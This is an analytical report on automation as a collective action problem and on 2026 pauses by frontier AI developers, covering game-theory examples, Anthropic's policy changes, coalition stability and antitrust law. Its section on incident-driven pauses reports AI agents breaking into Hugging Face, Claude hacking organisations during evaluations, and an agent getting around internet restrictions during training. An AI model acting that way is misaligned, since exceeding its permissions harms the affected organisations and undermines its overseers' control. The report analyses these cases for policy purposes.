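| 50 | 69.3% | +0.002 | 0.059 |

As the number of companies grows, the automation rate approaches 70%, twice the best joint rate, and the extra profit from automating disappears. The model therefore predicts that excess automation will be greatest in fragmented industries. This is a weak argument for monopoly, which can harm customers and workers in ways the model leaves out.

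The gap also depends on AI being neither too easy nor too hard to use. If *k* were 0.3 instead of 1, the companies would automate everything, which would also be their best joint choice. Each would earn 0.20 more per task-position than if nobody automated, while workers' income would fall to 30% of its former level. Like the German petrol stations, these companies would not be in a trap, and only workers would gain from restraint. For this reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn in the June 2026 version of their paper against treating the absence of a gap as harmless.

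The dilemma is starkest when AI saves little but costs nothing to integrate. If AI cost 0.8 per task and *k* were zero, each company would automate everything and end up 0.15 worse off per task-position than if none had automated. A company that refused alone would end up 0.30 worse off.

### Do laid-off workers recover their income?

The gap exists because laid-off workers recover only part of their lost wages, and it would disappear if they recovered all of them. If they recovered 65% instead of 30%, lost sales per task would fall to 0.175 and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15.

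Suppose laid-off workers move into better jobs and earn 130% of their old wages. Each automated task now adds 0.15 to the sector's sales, but the company that automates it receives only a seventh of that. Companies automate about 72% of their tasks, although 85% would be best for them jointly. They still have a collective action problem, but the remedy is more automation. An adviser who urged restraint would make things worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that building data centres and energy infrastructure could create enough well-paid work to produce this result. They think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses, as Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993.

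A study that tracked only dismissed workers would put *η* too high, because it would miss the people whom nobody hired. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which AI costs 70% of a human wage and competes with people for jobs. About 94% of dismissed workers find work again at some point, yet unemployment ends 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI. Even with dismissals banned, an average of five fewer people have jobs at the end, because AI fills openings that people would have filled. The simulation doesn't show how large the error in *η* would be in a real labour market, but researchers could guard against it by including new applicants.

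Falling wages would narrow the gap too, because companies gain less from replacing cheaper workers. If the wage in the example dropped from 1 to 0.8, companies would automate 46% of their tasks and the best joint rate would be 22%. The gap would close only if wages approached the cost of AI, and workers would then have little to spend even if they kept their jobs.

### Where the money goes

The baseline also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, each company would behave as if it had three rivals instead of six, and would automate about 61% of its tasks instead of 65%. The best joint rate would still be 35%, so in this example the result depends little on this assumption.

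*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a broader model and gives a less settled picture. It compares two scenarios. In one, the losses fall heavily on low-skilled workers, and automation reduces their income and consumption. In the other, productivity gains dominate, and total output and consumption rise. Favourable effects on demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, although a small group owns most shares and spends only part of what it earns from AI. Whether the overall effect is positive or negative depends on who gains the income and who can retrain. Showing that one company ignores its rivals' lost sales doesn't settle either question.

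Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their use of a single sector a cautious assumption, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. But spending elsewhere can also rise. Automation shifts income to owners, who save more of it. Interest rates fall, and other people borrow the savings and spend them, perhaps on buildings or equipment. The original sector's sales are still down, so its companies might still wish they had all held back, but total demand in the economy has not fallen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a corrective tax would not be justified in that case. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or when laid-off workers can't borrow to keep up their spending. This argument lies outside their model, which covers a single period and has no interest rate.

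The measure of the loss also leaves out outside customers, because it counts only profits and wages. In the baseline, the sector produces and sells the same quantity however much it automates, and the price falls as spending falls, so these customers get more for their money. Omitting this gain helps explain why the best automation rate in the example would be zero if a planner gave workers' income one-third of the weight and profits two-thirds. Few people would accept such an extreme result without first asking what customers gain.

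An economy's openness also matters. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a small country whose companies rent capital at a world price. Its workforce is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation moves tasks to machines without reducing employment. The model thus assumes there is no unemployment, just as the baseline layoff model assumes wages don't adjust. Separately, if most of exporters' customers live abroad, local layoffs hardly affect their sales, so they lose little from one another's automation and would gain little from agreeing to limit it.

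Real companies also differ in size, and a larger one bears more of the harm it causes. If revenue follows size, a company with 40% of the market automates 56% of its tasks, while one with 5% automates about 68%. The uniform price also matters because it prevents a company from charging more for human service.

### When human service needs a healthy market

Automation is a dominant strategy in this model partly because rivals' layoffs reduce a company's revenue by the same amount whether or not it has automated. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a company that keeps a full team earns more from each additional customer, because people can tailor and check the work, but it must pay the team even when business is slow. An automated company earns less from each additional customer but has lower fixed costs. A company that would keep its team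 when demand is strong may therefore automate when demand is weak.

Suppose a full team costs 1 and automation would replace 56% of it. For each unit of spending in the market, a company with a full team earns 0.3 more than an automated one before payroll. If every company keeps its team, spending is 2. Keeping the team then brings in an extra 0.60 and costs an extra 0.56, so companies keep their teams. If every company automates, the lost wages reduce spending to 1.72. Keeping the team then brings in only an extra 0.52, which is less than the extra 0.56 it costs. Both outcomes are stable, as in an assurance game. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows Banerjee and Wang's equations for a fixed wage.

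In such a market, expectations alone can start a wave of layoffs, but only under fairly narrow conditions. With the figures above, companies always keep their teams if automation would replace less than about 52% of them, and always automate if it would replace more than 60%. The range between these thresholds generally shrinks when wages can fall. Banerjee and Wang treat Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result as the case where workers' spending is too weak to change a company's preferred choice. An adviser therefore needs to know how much more a company with human staff earns from an extra customer, which neither paper measures directly in a real industry.

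### An automation-driven slump

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, examines the lost spending across a whole economy. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, owners of capital save more as they grow richer, and wages adjust slowly. Advances in AI let machines do more tasks, which raises the amount the economy could produce but shifts income from workers to owners.

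The result depends on the central bank. In the main example, the owners' share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and potential output rises by 10%. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output multiplied by the owners' share stays constant, so actual output falls by about 7%. If it adjusts rates to keep everyone employed, output rises. Workers' consumption drops at first but later passes its original level.

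Two things limit what the central bank can do. Early on, full employment may require higher inflation, because real wages have to fall while contract wages are slow to change. Later, weak spending may call for an interest rate below zero, which the central bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf favour subsidising wages, or cutting taxes on labour, to support workers' spending and reduce inflation. They say they are not predicting a slump, and describe their numerical example as highly speculative.

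They call the slump a coordination failure, but companies in their model always find it profitable to automate as much as the technology allows, so they would do so even if they were sure their rivals would hold back. Holding back alone would also be harder than in the layoff model, because competition pushes the price of each task down to the lowest cost of doing it. A company that kept using people for a task that machines do more cheaply would lose money on every unit it sold.

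The papers also differ on who loses. In the layoff example, owners and workers would both gain from joint restraint. In Fornaro and Wolf's simplest case, owners consume as much after automation as before because their larger share of income makes up for lower output, so workers bear the whole loss. Owners would then have no reason to pay for an agreement to hold back, so the recommendation should go to the central bank or the government instead.

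### What employment data can show

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000-person workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as evidence that companies are heading towards mass automation. The example shows that a company attributed job cuts to AI and expected others to follow, but not that the cuts reduced anyone else's sales.

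Even accurate totals of jobs lost to AI would not reveal a trap. In the seven-company example, 35% of positions disappear when companies do what is best for them jointly, so a researcher would still need to know whether layoffs had gone beyond that point. Timing is another problem. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before the jobs that AI helps create. Its baseline estimates, from 84 observations, are −9.39 for incumbents and +5.94 for work that originates later, or −3.46 in total. The standard errors are 6.57, 7.17 and 9.77, so the data can't distinguish any of these effects from zero. Giving every industry equal weight changes the total to +28.79, with a standard error of 39.78, so the estimates are compatible with either a large loss of jobs or a large gain.

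Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose detecting the trap by looking for profits that fall while companies lay off many workers. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this test, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly. The test could also miss a trap. In the seven-company example, profits are 0.016 higher than before automation, when they could have been 0.061 higher. They would fall below their starting level only if AI cost more than 0.35 per task, instead of 0.3. Profits could also fall for an ordinary reason, such as a price war in which companies pass their savings on to customers.

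A better test would compare sales at similar shops or service companies that have not automated, in towns where other employers made large AI-related job cuts and in towns where they did not. If sales fell more in the towns with cuts, that would be evidence of the lost spending on which the model depends. Researchers would also have to follow workers' incomes for several years and check whether the spending had moved elsewhere. Employment figures from 2026 can help identify towns and industries to study, but they don't include the sales, profits and long-term incomes the test requires.

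## What happened when AI developers held back alone

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, provide more direct evidence than employment figures because some of them held back in 2026 while rivals carried on. Early that year, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By the end of November, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had each stopped or delayed important work more than once. But Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate.

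### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out the safeguards the company would need for models with particular dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

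Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that language. Anthropic now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do. It recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields.

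| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

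The list omits the case where a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when holding back alone has the greatest downside. The promise in the second row is close to a conditional commitment, a pledge to hold back if named others verifiably do the same. Such a pledge can work in an assurance game.

Anthropic said it withdrew the pledge because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a competitive loss that it only expected.

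Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also described trouble measuring danger when it announced the new version. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. That left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would face the same obstacle, though it could wait longer.

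The pledge had always been conditional. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. Later it could do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

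Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worry that dropping the pledge makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, and that a risk report will never alarm the public the way a real pause would. But the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. On balance, they prefer a weaker promise to one the company would break.

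The earlier policy did change behaviour where the burden was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, with a burden it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in all. One company's example can evidently spread a practice through an industry, though publishing a safety framework is far less burdensome than stopping a training run.

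### Restraint without a pledge

Anthropic was keeping its strongest model off the general market the same month it withdrew the pledge. The table lists the main times the two companies held something back. Most of the dates and durations come from the companies themselves.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly a week |
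| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| Announced 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
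| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days |

In 2025, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a week after safety staff warned that it might help someone make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, ordered further tests even though rivals were hurrying to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says he found the decision painful. The testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.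 Few customers are likely to change suppliers over so short a delay.

Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos. Mowshowitz wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #163* in April 2026 that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered it to cybersecurity companies so they could repair software before attackers had the same tool. Amodei later wrote that by waiting, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches).

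Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos because it was ahead of its competitors and had other models to sell. Mowshowitz puts its annual recurring revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion in early April. These figures show that withholding its best model was not about to put Anthropic out of business, though not how much it would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches.

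When OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it too had a substitute to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun rolling out earlier that month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the new model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Such behaviour is also a product defect. A business that lets an AI system work on its accounts wants the system to stay within its instructions, so some of the sales OpenAI gave up might have led to complaints or lawsuits.

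### Pauses that followed an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused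 any part of its development over safety.

The pause was narrow because smaller training runs continued, but some of the burden was lasting. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. A company loses the two weeks only once, but a rival without such monitoring avoids the extra computing every time it runs a model.

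After an incident, carrying on also becomes riskier for the developer. Another break-in could have brought OpenAI lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. *Gambling with our lives* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Because so much of the risk fell on OpenAI itself, two weeks of restraint may have been its better choice whatever its rivals did.

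On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. A month later, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause is harder to assess. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It didn't estimate that cost or give the length of the pause. Press reports at the time linked the decision to further incidents, including one in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI also complained of making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It paused without the confidence in its rivals that an assurance game requires, which makes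 sense if the loss from pausing was small or the danger of continuing was large.

OpenAI's rivals did not stop in the meantime. In August Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta in its title. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. These releases gave customers alternatives, but they don't show how many left OpenAI because of its pauses.

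### Six weeks without an incident

Amodei announced Anthropic's November measures in an essay that also called for legislation. The company delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the halt to general releases and the 14-day rule. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Researchers may still use a new model for safety work during the 14 days.

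Anthropic used the time partly to protect itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Theft of a model could put dangerous abilities in the wrong hands, and it would also give a competitor the product of Anthropic's investment. A developer therefore has a private reason to prevent theft, even if nobody else slows down.

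Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks bring as much progress as 12 weeks did then, although delaying one training run does not halt all progress.

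The waiting rule is probably less of a burden. If a company advanced the frontier with a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the company would lose only the newest model's advantage over it during the wait.

Anthropic was well placed to bear these costs. It released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and its stock market listing ten days later raised $81 billion. A company with one ageing product and little cash would find six weeks of holding back much harder.

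Amodei believes that one company's restraint can also change what its rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. This theory is plausible for inexpensive practices but much less certain for delays, because rivals that copy a delay lose time while those that ignore it gain an advantage. Google's autumn releases gave no sign that it was adopting similar restraint.

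In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company that stays at the front to set an example also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI sooner. He thinks it could set the example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks the leader has more influence. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would not treat his six-week delay as evidence that Anthropic could stop for years.

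### Were the pauses commercially convenient?

Tech Trenches reads the November announcement as marketing. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, and had described as a business risk that safety measures might slow its progress. After the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as an act of responsibility. New products had arrived on schedule, but a training run that customers could not see and the general release of some newer models had been delayed. The blog finds that Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 repeatedly coincided with a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that this doesn't prove anyone timed them.

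Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that restraint was profitable, because a major stock index added the company that day and funds tracking the index had to buy its shares. But it does suggest that investors weren't alarmed by the delay.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so the length of the delay rests on the company's word. The prospectus provides some support, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but they were studying how fast its models were improving, not whether a training run began late. The OpenAI incident has outside confirmation, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, but OpenAI is the only source for what it lost by pausing.

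The commercial explanation fits the November delay, which was short and left existing products on sale, better than it fits Mythos. Anthropic kept Mythos, its strongest model, from most customers for about four months and gave up part of its lead, although the restriction may also have advertised the model's power. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

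If the pauses were profitable, they served the developers' own interests, so the developers were not trapped in those decisions. If the pauses were costly, the developers accepted a loss and survived it. Either way, a developer can hold back alone for weeks or months. It is unknown whether one would continue after a rival overtook it. Anthropic could test this in January 2027, if its safety work is unfinished and a competitor has moved ahead.

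### When to recommend restraint by one developer

The case for a single-actor remedy is strongest when its benefit doesn't depend on rivals adopting it too. If OpenAI prevents its agents from breaking into other companies, those companies are safer from OpenAI's agents even while Google releases new models. But if the goal is to give society more time to prepare for advanced AI, one developer's delay achieves little when another reaches the same capability a few weeks later.

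The developer must also be able to withstand the losses from holding back. Anthropic had a lead and other products when it withheld Mythos. OpenAI's August pause depended less on a lead, because after the break-in, continuing would have hurt OpenAI too. An adviser should therefore compare the length of the proposed delay with the developer's lead, check what it can sell in the meantime, and estimate how much of the harm from continuing would fall on the developer. A company that trails its rivals, has nothing else to sell and would bear little of the harm will probably refuse, and may be right that it could not survive the delay.

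The recommendation should include a way for outsiders to check compliance. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, and they could record when a training run was due to start, when it started, and which tests the company had to pass first. Without such a record, rivals have little reason to believe that a delay is real, and the public can't tell whether the company has made a sacrifice or only changed its schedule.

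It would be reasonable to ask a company with another model on sale to delay a release until an outside evaluator confirms that the new model stays within its permissions. It would not be reasonable to ask the company to stop training frontier models until the whole industry is safe, because a close competitor with weak safeguards could keep it waiting indefinitely. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

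## Agreements among rivals

A developer that won't stop while a close rival continues might still agree to stop if the rival does too. In a June 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause its own work temporarily if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, welcomes the statement but warns that American antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. An adviser who recommends one therefore has to show that the companies would keep it and that they could legally make it.

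### Promises and conditional commitments

A conditional commitment gives a rival a reason not to automate that a plain promise doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two alarm companies, if A promises to keep its agents, B can still earn $12 million by automating, which leaves A with $2 million. If A instead commits to do whatever B does, B earns $10 million by keeping its agents and $6 million by automating, so it keeps them.

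A's promise works only if B believes it. Once B has kept its agents, A would earn $2 million more by automating, so something, such as a contract with a penalty, has to stop A from breaking its promise. In the assurance game, A would lose $2 million by breaking it, so B needs much less proof.

Anthropic's statement isn't a binding commitment. It describes what the company expects to do, and it doesn't define which developers count as near the frontier. On the strictest reading, a single developer's refusal would release Anthropic, which is why Tech Trenches called the statement a pledge that the company would never have to keep.

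A lower threshold would make such a pledge more likely to take effect. Suppose five rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to join. A pledge that requires all five would take effect only 59% of the time, while one that requires four would take effect 92% of the time. If only four join, though, they would have to hold back while one competitor doesn't.

Timing is also difficult, because two companies that each wait for the other to stop first will both keep going. They need to agree on a date or event at which both will stop. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. How the pause ends affects who joins, since a company that would accept a three-month pause may refuse one with no end date.

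### What would keep a company from cheating

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the employers in their layoff model would be self-enforcing, but those employers choose only once. If the same seven companies chose every year, a company that broke the agreement could later lose what it had gained.

If all seven companies agree to stop automating at 35% of their tasks, each one's profit per task-position rises from 0.016 to 0.061. A company that secretly continues to 65% earns 0.106, or 0.045 more than an honest member. If the others find out and abandon the agreement for good, the cheat's profit falls back to 0.016 in every later year, 0.045 less than under the agreement.

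Let *d* be the value that a company places today on a dollar of next year's profit, and *t* the number of years before the others notice that it is cheating. In this example, computed here from the paper's profit equation, cheating loses money when *dᵗ* is above one-half. This requires a *d* above 0.5 if the others notice after one year, and above 0.87 if they take five. A company that discounts future profit at 10% a year has a *d* of about 0.91, so it would stay honest even if the others took five years to notice. A company that expects to close within a year or two would cheat. An AI developer would also cheat if it expected a few months' secret lead to decide the race, because its rivals would have no later chance to punish it.

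Rivals can punish a breach only if they can detect it. Alarm companies could easily check on one another, because a caller soon knows whether a person or a machine has answered. AI training is much harder to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. A breach can also be hard to define. For example, Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

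*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that companies would still control this arrangement until they settle on and publish the measures they are committing to.

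Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative opposed to Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Competitors would have more reason to trust an evaluator that all the companies jointly chose and paid.

### How many companies would stay

A threat to abandon the agreement if one company leaves may not be believable, because carrying it out hurts everyone. If one of the seven companies leaves, the other six earn 0.016 each by giving up the agreement and 0.0475 each by continuing without that company. A company thinking of leaving can work out that the others would earn more by continuing.

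A more cautious test assumes that after one member openly leaves, the rest do whatever is then best for them. A coalition is self-enforcing if each member does at least as well by staying as by leaving. The table, computed here from the same equation, applies this test to the seven companies. Members choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit, and companies outside the coalition automate 65% of their tasks.

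| Companies in the coalition | Rate that members choose | Profit of each member | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.0175 | 0.0163 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.0213 | 0.0213 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0275 | 0.0313 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.0363 | 0.0463 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.0475 | 0.0663 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.0613 | 0.0913 |

A coalition of four breaks up. Each member earns 0.0275, but one that left would earn 0.0313, because it could automate freely while the other three still limited their automation to 55%. In a coalition of three, a member earns the same whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest size at which no member gains by leaving.

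The limit of three companies doesn't depend on the size of the industry, as long as each company automates some of its tasks but not all. Measured in units of (*ℓ*/*N*)²/*k*, a member of a coalition of *m* companies gives up (*m*² − 1)/2 by holding back on automation. If it left, the others would automate more, and it would lose 2(*m* − 1) in sales. That loss is at least as large as what it gives up by staying only when *m* is three or less.

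An agreement among three of the seven companies can still lower the industry's average automation rate from 65% to about 61%, the same reduction as when one company stops alone at 35%. The lone company loses 0.045 in profit, whereas each of the three gains 0.005, or $250,000 a year if it has 1,000 positions at $50,000. The four companies outside the agreement gain $750,000 each without doing anything. Together, the seven get about a quarter of the extra profit that full cooperation would bring.

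Even these three can't rely on promises alone, because if one of them secretly continued to 65% while the other two stayed at 55%, it would earn 0.0263 instead of 0.0213. The coalition holds only if members notice a departure and respond to it.

The economist Scott Barrett used the same kind of test on pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that a treaty could keep many members only when full cooperation would improve little on what countries did separately. Some of Barrett's countries pollute more when others pollute less. The layoff companies have one advantage over them, because companies outside the coalition don't automate more in response to it.

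The limit of three would be less of a problem for frontier AI than for call centres, because few companies train the most capable AI systems. But those companies differ in size and in how much they fear the risks, while the companies in the model are identical. An adviser could replace the model's invented profits with estimates for the real members, then use the same arithmetic to test whether a proposed group would stay together.

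### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Someone who sues under it over a pause must therefore prove that the companies agreed to pause. If a company decides on its own to pause, it has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not prohibit the pause.

If there was an agreement between competitors, courts usually judge it under the rule of reason, which compares its benefits to competition with its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output because the companies agree not to develop or release products.

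Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such limits are very likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception in that case and applied the rule of reason, because college sports can't exist without some joint rules, but it still struck down a limit on televised football games. AI developers would find it harder to claim this exception, since each can build a model without the others' cooperation.

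Even under the rule of reason, a court might strike down a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers.

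The layoff example shows why courts are suspicious of agreements among rivals. If all seven companies stopped automating at 35% instead of 65%, workers would have more to spend and the sector's price would rise by 0.105 per unit. For companies that earned 0.90 per task-position before anyone automated, this is an increase of about 6%. The agreement would protect jobs, but customers would see competitors make an agreement and then raise prices.

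Verification and penalties increase the legal risk of an agreement. An inspection schedule, a duty to notify competitors and a fine for leaving would make companies keep the agreement, but they also help to show that it exists and what its terms are. A developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government can't stop. Felstead argues that these risks discourage even agreements that a court might eventually approve.

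### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet safety thresholds set in advance. Unlike a general promise to slow down, the scheme specifies when a pause starts and ends.

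Suppose company A's model fails a hacking test while company B is preparing to release a similar model. Under a voluntary agreement, each company decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure is the only penalty. The legal risk is low, but B can go ahead with its release, so A still risks losing ground if it pauses.

If rivals A and B have signed a pausing agreement and A fails a test, B has to stop too. B's customers then lose a product because of B's promise to a competitor, and a court could hold the agreement illegal per se. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but A's failed test would still keep B's product off the market, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement between A and B.

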